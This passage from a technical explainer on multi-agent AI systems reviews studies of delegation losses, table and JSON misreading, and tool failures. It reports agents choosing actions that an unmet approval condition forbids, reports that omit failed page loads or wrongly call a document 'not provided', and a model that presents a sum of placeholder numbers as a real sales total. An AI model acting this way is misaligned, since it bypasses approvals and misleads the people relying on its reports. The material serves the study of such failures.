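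The researchers built a set of such office tasks, each with an unmet condition, a list of possible actions and a record of which actions the condition forbids. One model reviewed the full task, a model then wrote the handoff message, and a separate call chose an action. The acting model received the message but not the full policy. In all 1,296 runs of the main experiment, which covered six model configurations, the reviewer had correctly identified the unmet condition, so any later loss came from the handoff or the acting model.

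In the control runs, the message carried the requirement forward unchanged. The other runs changed it in specific ways:

| Handoff message | Requirement weakened or lost | Forbidden action chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement carried forward unchanged (control) | 0% | 0% |
| Approval left for a later agent to sort out | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Repeated summarising | 97.2% | 31.9% |
| Repeated statements that the risk is low | 76.4% | 33.3% |
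| Requirement absorbed into an existing plan | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Similar past case cited in place of approval | 38.3% | 24.2% |
| Summary with a fixed structure | 27.8% | 0% |

Repeated summarising damaged the most messages, but leaving the approval to someone else led to nearly twice as many forbidden actions. A short summary may contain too little information, whereas telling the next agent that the approval can wait gives it a reason to go ahead.

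These rates don't show how often orchestrators weaken requirements in ordinary use. The researchers designed conditions that put pressure on the message, and they told the acting model to treat the message as authoritative and not to let mere caveats stop it. The results also varied greatly by model. Averaged over all conditions, including the controls, DeepSeek-V4-Pro in its thinking mode chose a forbidden action in 58.3% of runs. GPT-5.4-mini never did, although 22.7% of its messages weakened the requirement.

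Sun and colleagues then repaired 64 damaged messages by restoring four pieces of information: the instruction to stop, the condition that had to be met, who could resolve it, and what to do in the meantime. The rate of forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to zero. The repair also replaced each message's recommended action with a safe one, so the restored information may not account for the whole drop.

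In a separate comparison, 81.2% of runs with no repair ended in a forbidden action. Adding only the unmet condition reduced this to 73.4%, but adding only the instruction to stop reduced it to zero. The message therefore has to state what the next agent must not do; saying that approval is missing isn't enough. In the airport brief, "do not use a forecast; if the actual figure is missing, report that" gives the worker an instruction it can follow, whereas "the 2025 figure may not be out yet" is only a caveat.

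Telling the acting model to check for authorisation also prevented most forbidden actions, cutting the rate from 85.2% to 1.6%. But this did not change the message itself, so the problem returns if another agent later reads the message without that instruction.

### What reports leave out

Workers are useful because they condense what they read, but condensing also makes them drop facts. *Governance at the Boundary* (Li and Wang, 2026) measured this on simulated bank checks for money laundering. When an orchestrator directed workers running on Qwen2.5-32B, an older and fairly small model, 22 of the 26 relevant facts the workers found were lost in the handoffs. With the stronger gpt-4.1-mini, one in 18 was lost. A single agent can't lose facts this way because it has no report to write.

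The lost facts made some decisions too lenient and others too strict. In one task, a report left out a hidden owner of a company, and the bank failed to screen that person. In another, the worker found that a customer's birth date and nationality did not match those of a politician with the same name, but this detail did not reach the orchestrator, which treated the innocent customer as a risk. Telling agents to be more cautious would help in the first case but make the second worse.

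The exact percentages deserve little weight. The scoring checked each message for particular terms, so it may have counted some paraphrased facts as lost. Both models also did the job poorly, with full success in only 8 of 596 runs.

Uncertainty is lost between agents even more easily than facts are. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) points out that agents usually pass on only the answer they chose, so their messages can be identical even when their certainty is very different. For example, one worker might find 41.2 million on the airport's own page, while a second finds 41.2 million on one site and 40.8 million on another, and picks the larger number. If both report "41.2 million", the orchestrator has no reason to check the second worker's figure more carefully.

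Workers' reports also often omit failed attempts to open a page. In *Lost in Delegation*, between 13% and 20% of attempts returned a 403 error, meaning the site refused access. A single agent receives the error and can try another source. In one delegated run, the orchestrator told a worker to use the World Bank's website, but the site blocked the worker, which didn't mention this in its report. The orchestrator kept sending requests that were blocked in the same way.

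On items where a page was inaccessible, the single agent still got 73% right, compared with 54% under forced delegation and 52% under optional delegation. Unreported errors probably contribute to the gap, but the comparison can't show how much, because the setups may have had errors on different items.

A vague failure report can be as harmful as none. In one A²-Failures scenario, a team had to find the winner of the 2026 football World Cup, and only one agent had web access. After its built-in page reader rejected two requests, that agent told the others it couldn't look anything up, and the team failed. In another run, an agent with the same kind of access used a command-line tool instead and found the result. If the first agent had said which tool failed, another agent could have suggested using the command line.

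Orchestrators also report information as missing when another agent has it. In an antitrust case, the lead agent wrote in its final memo that it had not reviewed an expert's report "because not provided". Another agent on the team had the report, but the lead had not contacted any of the other three agents. A reader of the memo would reasonably conclude that the client had failed to supply the document.

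### When the orchestrator overrules the worker

Even a correct and complete report is useful only if the orchestrator accepts it. In one run from *Lost in Delegation*, a gpt-oss-120b worker correctly reported that the novel *A Gathering of Shadows* came out in 2016. The orchestrator, running on the same model, recalled 2022, noted the disagreement, and concluded that the worker was wrong.

The orchestrator had instructions that described the worker as a specialist in factual questions, and the worker had web access while the orchestrator did not. It still preferred its memory. (A later section explains why a model's memory can outweigh the text in front of it.)

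Such cases are rare. Orchestrators questioned or rejected about 3% of all reports, and only 0.2% to 0.3% of the correct ones, so overruling can't account for a ten-point loss in accuracy. Orchestrators much more often sent the same task out again, which they did after 6.4% of correct reports on older facts and 8.8% of those on newer facts. GPT-5 did this most, for up to 54% of tasks on older GDP figures.

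Repeating a task can be a reasonable check, but it requires another full search, and the new worker may read the same page and make the same mistake. The orchestrators in this study had few other options because they couldn't open pages themselves. An orchestrator that has "2016" from a worker and "2022" from memory can only choose between the two numbers without checking the source.

An instruction to accept every report would have preserved the correct date for *A Gathering of Shadows*, but it would not have helped with *The Calamity Club*, where the orchestrator accepted a guess of 1913 without being told to. Too much trust seems to be a more common problem than too little. Shekkizhar and colleagues found no run in which an agent went back to a source to check another agent's factual claim. One lead agent praised the other agents' evidence as "Four distinct outlets, zero contradictions"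 without having opened any of the sources, though the evidence turned out to be real.

### What delegation saves

All these losses help the orchestrator by shortening its context. *RobotUse* (Lee, Baek and colleagues, 2026) measured this reduction in a system that controls a robot arm. The orchestrator sets a goal, such as picking up a cup. A worker then makes repeated attempts, studying camera images after each one, and reports the outcome, the reason for it and any unresolved problems.

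When the researchers gave all the work to a single agent with the same tools, the average input to each model call grew by a factor of 4.2, and total token use grew by a factor of 4.9. The single agent had to carry every old image and failed attempt through the rest of the run. Success fell from 45.0% to 40.8%, a difference of only five runs out of 120. Delegation therefore clearly reduced token use in this experiment but did not clearly improve success. This differs from Anthropic's experience, in which delegation typically increases token use.

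*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) expresses the trade-off as a simple model. A single agent's errors increase as its context grows, while a fresh agent starts from a short summary but loses something at the handoff. With the other quantities held fixed, the single agent's extra error at step *t* is:

$$a_t = g(c_0 + kt) - g(c_0 + s + k)$$

*g* is the model's error at a given context length, *c*₀ is the starting length, *k* is the length of text added at each step, and *s* is the length of the summary. If a new agent takes over for just one step, delegation eventually helps only if this extra error grows larger than the loss from one handoff.

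Delegation is more likely to reduce error when a worker gets several steps, because the handoff adds error only once, while a long context adds it at every step. Suppose a handoff adds 0.3 units of error and a long context adds 0.1 per step. Delegating one step adds more error than it avoids, but delegating five avoids up to 0.5 units and still adds only 0.3.

This fits the results fairly well. Looking up the publication years of five books takes only a few searches, and the single agents did it without much trouble, so handoffs added work for the teams with little benefit. A robot worker, by contrast, makes many attempts for each report it writes. Under this model, an orchestrator should delegate long, self-contained stretches of work and do short lookups itself if it has the tools for them.

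### Reports that the orchestrator can check

The obvious remedy for missing errors is to ask for them. Stojanovska and colleagues told workers to report every page they couldn't open, with its address, and repeated the test on newer GDP figures:

| Model and setup | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, optional delegation | 43% | 51% |
| GPT-5, forced delegation | 35% | 44% |
| gpt-oss-120b, optional delegation | 70% | 62% |
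| gpt-oss-120b, forced delegation | 73% | 64% |

One model improved and the other got worse, but three of the four new scores lie within the confidence intervals of the old ones, so there may be no real effect. An orchestrator that learns of a blocked page still has to know where else to look, and in this study it could act on that information only by writing another brief.

Sources may help more if the orchestrator can open them. In *SearchSwarm* (Lan, Chen and colleagues, 2026), workers must attach a web address to every important conclusion, and the orchestrator has its own browser. The paper tests this design with DeepSeek V3.2 on 200 questions from BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find online. A single agent scored 47.7. Adding only the ability to delegate raised the score to 50.0, and the full design raised it to 57.7.

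The full design also encourages delegation and requires fuller briefs that explain why the subtask matters and what the team has already ruled out. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of these changes from the effect of citations, but the behaviour of a model the researchers later trained on this design suggests that the links are useful. On the GAIA benchmark, its orchestrator tended to follow the links in its workers' reports, so 26.4% of its tool calls opened a page and only 11.1% ran a search. Shekkizhar and colleagues never saw an agent make this check on its own initiative.

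A web address alone is weak evidence, because models sometimes invent addresses. Lan and colleagues had to remove training examples that cited sources that did not exist. A quoted passage makes checking easier, because the orchestrator can search the page for the exact words instead of reading all of it.

Software can supply some of this information without relying on the worker. *Handoff Debt* (2026) describes notes for programming agents that take over unfinished work. The notes combine system records, such as which files changed and which test last failed, with the previous agent's account, including what remains uncertain. Software for a browsing team could likewise attach a list of the pages a worker opened and the errors it received, so the list would include a 403 error even if the worker left it out of its report.

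Quotation can also protect requirements that the orchestrator passes down. In *Signed but Not Safe* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), orchestrators copied each of the user's requirements word for word and added a condition that a program could check against the final decision. In runs without attempted tampering, this did not beat an ordinary structured message. With gpt-oss-20b, 11.1% of decisions broke a requirement, compared with 2.8% for the structured message, though the researchers did not test whether the difference was significant. When they gave another model, Qwen3-8B, a correct list of requirements, the remaining violations disappeared. The weak point was the orchestrator's extraction of the requirements, because exact copying does not restore requirements missing from the list.

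How much is lost also depends on which text an agent summarises. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) studied chains of agents that pass on notes of 300 characters. Most of the loss arose because each agent wrote its note from the previous note. When agents wrote notes of the same length from the full record, the two strongest models recovered 70% and 82% of the loss in the settings where it was largest. An orchestrator should therefore write a follow-up brief from the user's question and the original reports rather than paraphrase its last brief.

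For the airport, a report along these lines would take about 60 words:

> The airport's annual traffic table lists totals of "41,200" for 2025 and "39,500" for 2024. Both come from the column "Total", which counts thousands of passengers. The page marks the 2025 figure as provisional. Its address is (full address). I also tried to open the airport's 2025 annual report, but it returned a 403 error, and I found no other copy. I did not check whether the airport has since revised the 2024 figure.

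The orchestrator can convert the units itself, warn the user that one figure is provisional, and open the page if the numbers look wrong. If the worker had copied 25,500 by mistake, the orchestrator could catch the error from the quoted column heading, "International", without opening the page. It would have to open the page to catch the mistake if the worker had written "Total" beside the number instead.

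## Misread web pages and tables

A model rarely receives a web page as a person would see it. Software converts the page first, and each conversion can remove information the worker needs to interpret a number. For example, a worker may label an airport's international figure, 25,500, as "Total" because the text in its context doesn't show which column the number came from.

### From the browser to the context

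A browser draws a web page from HTML, a text format in which tags surround each piece of content. In a table, the tags mark every row, header and cell, and a header that covers several columns has a `colspan` attribute that gives the number of columns. A developer can give the model the page as HTML, as a simplified outline called the accessibility tree, as a screenshot, or as Markdown, a plain-text notation that separates table columns with vertical bars.

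HTML loses the least information, but it is very long. *Read More, Think More* (Enomoto, Obara and colleagues, 2026) reports 40,000 to 500,000 tokens per page for one benchmark of office tasks. Developers therefore prune the HTML. *Revisiting Observation Reduction for Web Agents* (2026) reviews methods including fixed rules that delete scripts, programs that keep only the elements most relevant to the task, and models that pick out the useful lines. A caption such as "in thousands" shares no words with a question about passenger totals, so a relevance filter could delete it and keep the numbers.

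Browsers build the accessibility tree for screen readers, the programs that read pages aloud to blind users. The tree leaves out decoration and lists headings, text and controls with their labels. In an example from *TimeWarp* (2026), an old Wikipedia home page becomes a series of lines such as "link 'Home', clickable, visible". *Building Browser Agents* (Vardanyan, 2025) shows a form field that takes more than 100 lines of HTML but only two entries in the tree.

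But the tree depends on how carefully someone built the page. Vardanyan notes that some sites put explanatory text at the very end of the page, with no link to the item it explains. A table's footnotes can lose their connection to the numbers in the same way. Google Sheets draws its cells as a picture, so they don't appear in the tree. Some software for web agents also deletes wrapper elements that have no name or content. *Region4Web* (2026) points out that related items then end up in a flat list. If the airport had built its table from such wrappers, the worker might receive six numbers in a row with no grouping.

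A screenshot preserves the layout but shows only the part of the page inside the browser window. When a worker scrolls down a long table, the headers can move off the screen, and the worker has to match the columns to headers in an earlier image. The prompt for Magentic-One's WebSurfer partly addresses this by also describing content outside the visible area. Small, closely packed cells remain difficult. *TableSeq* (2026) tested models on images of scientific tables by asking for the content of the cell at a given row and column. A Gemini model got 44.4% right and a GPT model 37.2%. Finding a cell by its position is probably harder than finding it by its headers, so these scores may understate how well the models would answer ordinary questions.

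Converting a page to plain text or Markdown can do the most damage. Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026) compared three common conversion programs in *Beyond a Single Extractor*. In the pages they inspected, jusText generally removed tables altogether. Resiliparse separated columns with spaces and sometimes merged them, while Trafilatura wrote Markdown tables but sometimes lost the contents of cells. They were studying text for training models, but a browsing tool that used the same programs would have the same problems. Models trained partly on Resiliparse's output averaged 11.9 on a test of table questions, compared with 3.7 for Trafilatura and 1.6 for jusText.

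If the airport marks its 2025 total with a small raised 1 for a footnote, converting the page to plain text may turn "41,200" into "41,2001".

### Cut off and summarised

Many tools shorten the converted page again. *Inside Claude Code's Web Tools* (2025) reports that Anthropic's programming agent converted a page's HTML to Markdown, cut the result at 100 KB, and gave it to a small, fast model with a question from the agent. The small model wrote a concise answer, with each quotation limited to 125 characters. According to Zyte, a web-scraping company, Anthropic's documentation describes the tool as "lossy by design", because the agent usually receives the small model's answer instead of the page. By default, Strands Agents' *strands.vended tools.web fetch.web fetch* also has an "analyst" agent read the page for the main agent.

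A figure may therefore pass through the small model, the worker and the orchestrator before it reaches the user. The worker's question to the small model is in effect another brief, and it too may leave something out.

Tables near the bottom of a page are especially at risk of being cut off, because menus and advertisements come first and use up the limit. Agent Ecosystem Testing, one person's project, tested Anthropic's fetch tool and found that 81% of the text of a short page came before the first heading, as did 97.5% of the text of a long page. Strands Agents inserts a visible marker where it cuts a page. Without a marker, a worker could conclude that the airport doesn't publish the table.

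Some content never reaches the converter. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* does not support websites that build their pages with JavaScript, so if a statistics page loads its table by script, the tool could return the introduction without the table.

### The airport table, misread

Statistical tables often have layered headers. Suppose the airport puts its six figures in one row, with the years above the types of traffic:

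```html
<caption>Passengers (in thousands)</caption>
<tr><th colspan="3">2025</th><th colspan="3">2024</th></tr>
<tr><th>Domestic</th><th>International</th><th>Total</th>
    <th>Domestic</th><th>International</th><th>Total</th></tr>
<tr><td>15,700</td><td>25,500</td><td>41,200</td>
    <td>15,300</td><td>24,200</td><td>39,500</td></tr>
```

In the browser, "2025" spans the three numbers on the left and "2024" the three on the right. Now suppose that a converter drops the tags and keeps only the top layer of headers:

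```
2025  2024
15,700  25,500  41,200  15,300  24,200  39,500
```

Nothing in this text shows that each year covers three numbers. A worker that matches headers to numbers by position pairs 2025 with 15,700 and 2024 with 25,500, and ignores the other four. It has taken domestic traffic for 2025 and international traffic for 2024. If it still knows that the figures are in thousands, it reports 15.7 million and 25.5 million passengers, and the orchestrator subtracts:

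$$15.7 - 25.5 = -9.8$$

The user reads that traffic fell by 9.8 million, or 38%, when it rose by 1.7 million, or 4.3%. A quick check may not catch the mistake, because both numbers are on the page. An orchestrator that searches for "15,700" will find it under the heading "2025".

The worker could have noticed that two headers cannot label six numbers one by one. It could also have recovered the layout by adding:

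$$15{,}700 + 25{,}500 = 41{,}200 \qquad 15{,}300 + 24{,}200 = 39{,}500$$

The row evidently has two groups, each ending in a total. This would have been clearer if the converter had also kept the lower layer of headers, where the labels repeat.

Losing the caption causes a different error. Without "in thousands", a worker that chooses the right cells reports 41,200 passengers for 2025 and 39,500 for 2024, and the orchestrator calculates a rise of 1,700 passengers instead of 1.7 million. The percentage is still right, because the missing factor of 1,000 cancels out:

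$$\frac{41{,}200 - 39{,}500}{39{,}500} = \frac{41{,}200{,}000 - 39{,}500{,}000}{39{,}500{,}000} \approx 4.3\%$$

The model's outdated memory is useful here. An airport that had 35.0 million passengers according to that memory is unlikely to have had 41,200, or about 113 a day. The error is worse when only one figure loses its unit, which can happen if two workers use different pages. If the figures are 41,200 for 2025 and 39.5 million for 2024, traffic seems to have fallen by 99.9%.

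### Telling the mistakes apart

The same airport table can produce several kinds of wrong answer:

| Mistake | What happens | Answer the user gets |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong table | The worker reads a table for January to June | The change over half-years |
| Wrong row or column | The worker takes the international figure for both years | A rise of 1.3 million, or 5.4% |
| Lost unit | The worker does not see "in thousands" | A rise of 1,700, or 4.3% |
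| Wrong calculation | The orchestrator divides by the 2025 total | A rise of 1.7 million, or 4.1% |

The international figures are especially likely to mislead because a rise of 5.4% is plausible, whereas anyone can find the faulty division by redoing the arithmetic with the numbers in the report.

To find out why a worker chose the wrong column, a developer has to compare the tool output in the trace with the original page, because the output alone may look complete. If the headers are intact in the output, the worker misread them, and a stronger model might do better. If the converter removed them, a stronger model could only infer what was missing, so the developer should fix the converter.

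### How well models read tables

*RealHiTBench* tests tables with layered headers. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *RealHiTBench*, collected 708 complex tables from 13 public sources, including national statistics offices, and wrote 3,752 questions about them with help from GPT-4o. People checked the questions and answers. Some tables have several layers of headers, and others have full-width rows that divide them into sub-tables. These are the percentages of answers that matched the reference exactly on two kinds of question:

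| Model and input | Checking facts | Reasoning with numbers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, image | 43.4 | 27.6 |
| GPT-4o, text | 60.3 | 38.7 |
| GPT-4o, text and image | 62.5 | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1, text | 70.9 | 70.3 |

The text was in LaTeX, a typesetting language that can record merged cells. DeepSeek-R1, which works through a problem at length before answering, did far better than GPT-4o with the same text. The text therefore contained most of the information GPT-4o needed, and GPT-4o had trouble reading the table or calculating. Its average score was also lower on larger tables. It fell from 56.5 for tables under 10,000 tokens to 30.8 for those over 20,000 when the tables were given as text, and from 42.5 to 13.5 when they were given as images.

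*MMTU* (Xing, He and colleagues, 2025) covers a wider range of work, with 28,136 questions on 25 tasks such as answering questions, joining tables and correcting data. GPT-5 scored highest, at 69.6%. The researchers attributed 38% of a sample of errors to misunderstanding the table, 28% to reasoning or code, and 18% to wrong or invented facts. In one case, the model chose the right operation for a table of baseball results but counted the sixth column as the fifth.

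Shuffling the columns also lowered scores, though it shouldn't change what a table means. GPT-4o could find a single fact in a long document almost perfectly but struggled to find one in a large table, especially one with many columns. This fits the airport example, where the worker has to match each number with its header.

Neither benchmark measures lost units well. The grading prompt in *Orthogonal Hierarchical Decomposition for Structure-Aware Table Understanding with Large Language Models* (2026) even instructs the grader to ignore the unit in an answer if the question already specifies it. A high score therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will notice a label such as "in thousands".

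Results seem to conflict on which table format works best. In a preliminary test by Wu and colleagues, LaTeX worked better than HTML, Markdown or CSV (comma-separated values). Xing and colleagues found that the strongest models did about equally well with Markdown, CSV and JSON, and somewhat worse with HTML. Models that answered without long reasoning did best with JSON, in which each value appears next to its column name.

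Enomoto and colleagues, however, found a large advantage for HTML when they gave models whole pages. They used 330 office tasks, such as sorting a list, reading a chart or ordering an item. Success rates depended strongly on the model:

| Model | Accessibility tree | HTML | Tree and screenshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 55.8% | 73.3% | 59.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.4% | 67.0% | 53.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 45.0% | 39.8% | 44.8% |
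| gpt-oss-20b | 46.4% | 27.6% | Cannot read images |

A format probably helps when it contains information that the alternatives leave out. A table with one row of headers has the same content in CSV as in HTML, so the HTML tags only make it longer. For a whole page, the HTML in this experiment included layout details that the tree lacked. GPT-5.1 still did 13.3 points better with HTML when the researchers wrote the tree in the same tagged notation, so the notation cannot explain the gap.

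HTML used about eight times as many tokens as the tree, and with it the weaker models more often tried to act on page elements that did not exist. Many of the tasks also involved clicking, so the gains don't all come from better reading. But GPT-5.1 solved about ten more of the 40 chart-reading tasks with HTML than with the tree.

### Where current models stand

By late 2026 the strongest models had improved greatly, but they still failed most of the hardest spreadsheet questions. *GDP.xlsx* (Garre, Mehta and Chen, 2026) tested 20 model configurations on 70 requests from professionals, each with a complete workbook or data file. A model could write code and had up to an hour. Its answer passed only if it met all of about 11 criteria, which often meant finding every item in a set and including no others. Google's Gemini 4 Argon passed the most requests, 38.3%, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with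 30.3%, and the median was 19.3%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, an earlier Google model, scored 28 points lower than Argon.

These scores understate how well the models handle everyday tables, because the professionals built the tasks around work in which AI models had already failed them. The benchmark is more useful for showing what goes wrong. In 21 of the 70 tasks, the answer depended on layout or formatting, such as colours, comments, crossed-out text or stacked headers. In 24, the model had to choose the right source within the file. One workbook's summary total omitted a row, and another workbook had a tab named for the wrong year.

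Garre and colleagues describe four failed attempts. One model found six of the nine rental contracts a user needed but missed three listed on another tab, one of them in a row hidden by a filter. Another model named the wrong electrical cabinet because the right one was labelled only in a diagram pasted into the workbook. GPT-6 Astra gave only three of eight codes from a medical data dictionary, though the values for those three were correct. It also said that a different workbook did not identify who handled a certification, though another tab did.

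These models missed evidence elsewhere in the file, and none simply copied a number from the wrong column, but four cases are too few to give rates. A worker looking up an airport total could similarly miss evidence if it read the annual table correctly but never opened the page with the revised figures.

### Keeping numbers with their headers

The simplest remedy for the flattened airport table is to keep its HTML tags, including `colspan`, and convert only the rest of the page to Markdown. This adds few tokens. Developers can also use a language model to convert pages. *AICC* (2025) describes a small model that preserves tables and formulas, though the evidence for it comes from training data rather than browsing.

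Weaker models may need the structure spelled out. Wu and colleagues had models list each header with its level and the columns it covers, then arrange the headers in a tree. A header *A* belongs under a higher-level header *B* if its columns lie within *B*'s:

$$B_{\text{start}} \le A_{\text{start}} \quad \text{and} \quad A_{\text{end}} \le B_{\text{end}}$$

In the airport table, "2025" covers columns 1 to 3 and "2024" covers columns 4 to 6, so the "Total" in column 3 belongs to 2025 and the "Total" in column 6 belongs to 2024. With this method, GPT-4o's score for reasoning with numbers in text rose from 38.7 to 53.3. The method also lets the model refine its answer over several rounds, but much of the gain comes from the tree. When the researchers removed the tree, GPT-4o's average score fell by 8.0 points. The model can't build the correct tree if the converter has discarded the information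 about which columns each header covers.

Reading an image as well as the text can restore some of what a converter loses, including colours and pasted diagrams. The benefit was small in both studies that tested it. GPT-4o gained 2.7 points on numerical questions, and GPT-5.1 gained 3.9 points when it saw a screenshot alongside the accessibility tree. Images can also distract a model, and Gemini 1.5 Pro fell from 63.6 to 56.7 on questions about table structure when it received both. A sensible arrangement is to copy the digits from the text and use the image to check which header they belong to.

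For larger tables, the worker can write code to extract the cells. Newer versions of Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* let Claude filter a page with code before the text enters its context. A program that selects the column headed "2025" and "Total" won't miscount columns, and it can also calculate the change and check that domestic and international traffic add up to the total. Xing and colleagues attribute much of reasoning models' success to their skill in writing code and splitting large tables into smaller parts.

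However, code works only on the data it loads. Garre and colleagues warn that the usual way of loading a workbook for analysis keeps the cell values but drops comments, drawings and formatting. A filter that selects only the airport's rows of numbers would also discard the words "in thousands". The worker should therefore look at the whole table once, with its caption and notes, before writing the program.

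Finally, the worker can return each number with all its headers and its unit, as the complete airport brief requires. This would help even with the flattened table, where a worker would see only "2025, 2024" above six numbers. Unless it guessed the type of traffic, it would have to leave that heading out, and the orchestrator could ask for it before subtracting anything.

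## Misread structured data and unnoticed tool failures

Many organisations also publish their data through an API, an interface that programs can query directly. The reply usually arrives as JSON. An API for the airport's traffic figures might return this:

```json
{
  "airport": "Airport X",
  "unit": "thousand passengers",
  "traffic": [
    {"year": 2025, "domestic": 15700, "international": 25500, "total": 41200},
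    {"year": 2024, "domestic": 15300, "international": 24200, "total": 39500}
  ]
}
```

Curly braces enclose a record, and square brackets enclose a list. Every number has its own label, so the worker doesn't have to match it to a distant column heading. But the label `total` appears twice, and the worker can tell the two apart only by the `year` in each record.

A worker can fail with this data in three ways. It may leave a brace out of its request, so the software cannot parse the request (split the text into names and values). It may receive the JSON above and report 39,500 as the total for 2025. Or it may misspell the airport's code, get an empty list, and report that the airport had no passengers. Only the missing brace is likely to produce an error message.

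### Output that a program cannot parse

Agents write JSON as well as read it, because software often expects tool calls and reports in that format. *When Agents Fail* (Islam, Ayon and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "parsing bug" for cases where a model's output does not fit the structure the parser expects. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (Shah, Morovati and colleagues, 2026) examined 385 faults from 40 software projects and found that mismatches of all kinds between data and its expected structure were the most common root cause, at 28.0%.

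One missing character can end a run. For *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?*, Roig (2025) read 900 traces from three models. In one, IBM's Granite 4 Small had to create a directory and two blank files, but it left the last brace off its tool call. The software returned an error message that reported no valid tool call and requested better JSON, but did not identify the location of the fault. The model tried 19 more times, repeating the call, adding needless escape characters and switching tools, but never added the brace. Granite completed the same task in the other 29 runs that Roig read.

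Such errors can account for much of a team's low score. Huang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *MASLab*, looked into the failures of AgentVerse, a team design in which a model first has to list a set number of agents in a prescribed format. With a small model, Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, the failures divided as follows:

| Test | Wrong answer | Format error | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 79.66% | 22.34% | 102.00% |
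| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 47.11% | 52.89% | 100.00% |
| MATH | 42.56% | 57.44% | 100.00% |

The shares in the GPQA-Diamond row add up to 102%, so the row contains a mistake. One figure is probably two points too high, which would not change the overall pattern. Huang and colleagues chose this case because AgentVerse had done unusually badly with the model, so the shares don't represent teams in general.

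Most current models produce valid JSON almost every time. In *EHR-Bench* (2026), which tests models on recruitment tasks, a strict parser could read all 872 of GPT-5.6-Sol's responses to one task, 99.8% of Kimi K3's and 98.4% of Claude Opus 5's. The exception was MiniMax-M3, at 34.2%. A looser search found a verdict in every MiniMax-M3 response, and 70.1% of those verdicts were right, so the strict parser had discarded many correct answers.

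### How well models read JSON

Kate, Rizk and colleagues (2025), in *How Good Are LLMs at Processing Tool Outputs?*, tested the next step, in which a model has valid JSON and must get the answer out of it. The researchers, most of them at IBM, collected real responses from six interfaces covering hotels, hotel rooms, car rentals, aircraft seats, shoes and company filings. The responses averaged 24,000 to 74,000 characters, depending on the interface. The 1,298 questions were of three types:

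- **Extraction (580 questions):** return a single value, such as the area of a named type of hotel room.
- **Filtering (394):** list every record that meets a condition, such as the hotels with free parking.
- **Aggregation (324):** combine several records, for example by counting them.

The set is less varied than its size suggests, because the questions come from 50 templates and 40% of them concern hotel rooms.

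Merging records to lengthen the JSON responses from 10,000 to 80,000 tokens reduced GPT-4o's accuracy by 7% and Mistral Large's by 91%. The researchers also placed the record with the answer at eight positions in the longest responses. Models did best when it was near the end, and accuracy varied with position by 5% for GPT-4o and 75% for Mistral Large. An API that lists its newest records first, as the airport's does, would put the 2025 figures near the start of a long list, where the models were less accurate.

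The researchers then compared two ways of working. A model could read the JSON and answer directly, or it could write a short Python program that extracted the answer. These are the percentages of exactly correct answers for three of the 15 models:

| Model and method | Extraction | Filtering | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, direct | 94.8 | 41.9 | 59.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, code | 65.3 | 50.0 | 72.2 |
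| GPT-4o, direct | 91.4 | 44.4 | 46.0 |
| GPT-4o, code | 72.6 | 63.7 | 74.1 |
| gpt-oss-120b, direct | 30.9 | 0.0 | 58.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b, code | 78.3 | 60.4 | 88.6 |

Using code worked better overall than answering directly for 12 of the 15 models, according to the study's detailed results (its text gives 13). Code helps with filtering and aggregation because a program applies the same condition to every record and counts accurately. To list the rooms that cost less than $112.89, a model that answers directly has to compare every price without running a program and keep track of which rooms qualify.

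For extraction, 10 of the 15 models did better when they answered directly. A model answering directly only has to copy the value from its context, whereas a program can fail if the model has misjudged where a field is or what type of value it holds. For instance, prices in one interface are text that begins with "USD", so a program that treats them as numbers will crash.

Code's advantage came partly from the strict scoring. Exact matching penalises any extra text, and models that answer directly tend to add some. One reasoning model's responses averaged 1,044 characters on questions whose correct answers averaged six characters. A second, looser score accepted a right answer inside a longer text. On that score, when the models were told to reason step by step, direct answers beat code on aggregation for 10 of the 15 models. The looser score may favour long answers, but the result shows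 that code is not always necessary.

Adding a schema that gave each field's type improved the code written by 14 models, by up to 12.6 points, but it helped fewer than half of the models when they answered directly. The schema could not replace the data, because a schema does not always show details such as the "USD" before a price. Programs were most accurate when the model had seen the full response, and a shortened response was better than none.

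Newer models have since replaced all 15, so these scores are better for comparing methods than for judging what a worker can do in late 2026. Having the model write code has become more common. *Agent Lifecycle Toolkit (ALTK)* (2026), for example, describes a ready-made component that has the model write a parser and returns only the answer the parser extracts.

### The right field in the wrong record

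Kate and colleagues also went through 50 failures by GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B by hand. Most were of four kinds:

| Error | Example |
|---|---|
| Misread structure | A model gives the area of a different type of hotel room |
| Ambiguous names | One response has `name`, `room_name` and `name_without_policy`, each with a different value |
| Wrong format | Asked for a value alone, a model returns a small JSON record |
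| Failed code | A program assumes the wrong type of data or looks for a field in the wrong place |

The hotel-room error is hard to notice because the wrong answer was a real room area from the right hotel. The model read the correct field, `area`, but from another room's record.

Models can make the same mistake with nested records. One question was about the arrival airport of flight 1406, the first leg of a journey from Munich to Stockholm via Helsinki. The JSON gave an arrival airport for the whole journey and another for each leg. The model answered Stockholm, but flight 1406 lands in Helsinki.

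Removing irrelevant data from each response raised accuracy by 8 to 38 points, depending on the model. The researchers used the correct answer to decide which parts to keep, so these gains are an upper limit on what a real filter could achieve.

### Made-up tool results

Sometimes a model supplies a result that no tool returned. Roig describes a run in which Granite 4 Small had to calculate a regional sales total from data files. After several programs failed, the model ran a small test that added 123.45 and 67.89, apparently placeholders. The test also failed, because of a stray character. The model next ran a one-line program that printed "Hello World", which worked. It then wrote its answer to a file, giving the regional total as 191.34, which is the sum of the two test numbers.

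This figure is the sum of the two numbers in the failed test. The program never produced it, and it had nothing to do with the sales data. In other runs, the same model put a few invented rows into a database and queried those, so the tool outputs were genuine but described fake data.

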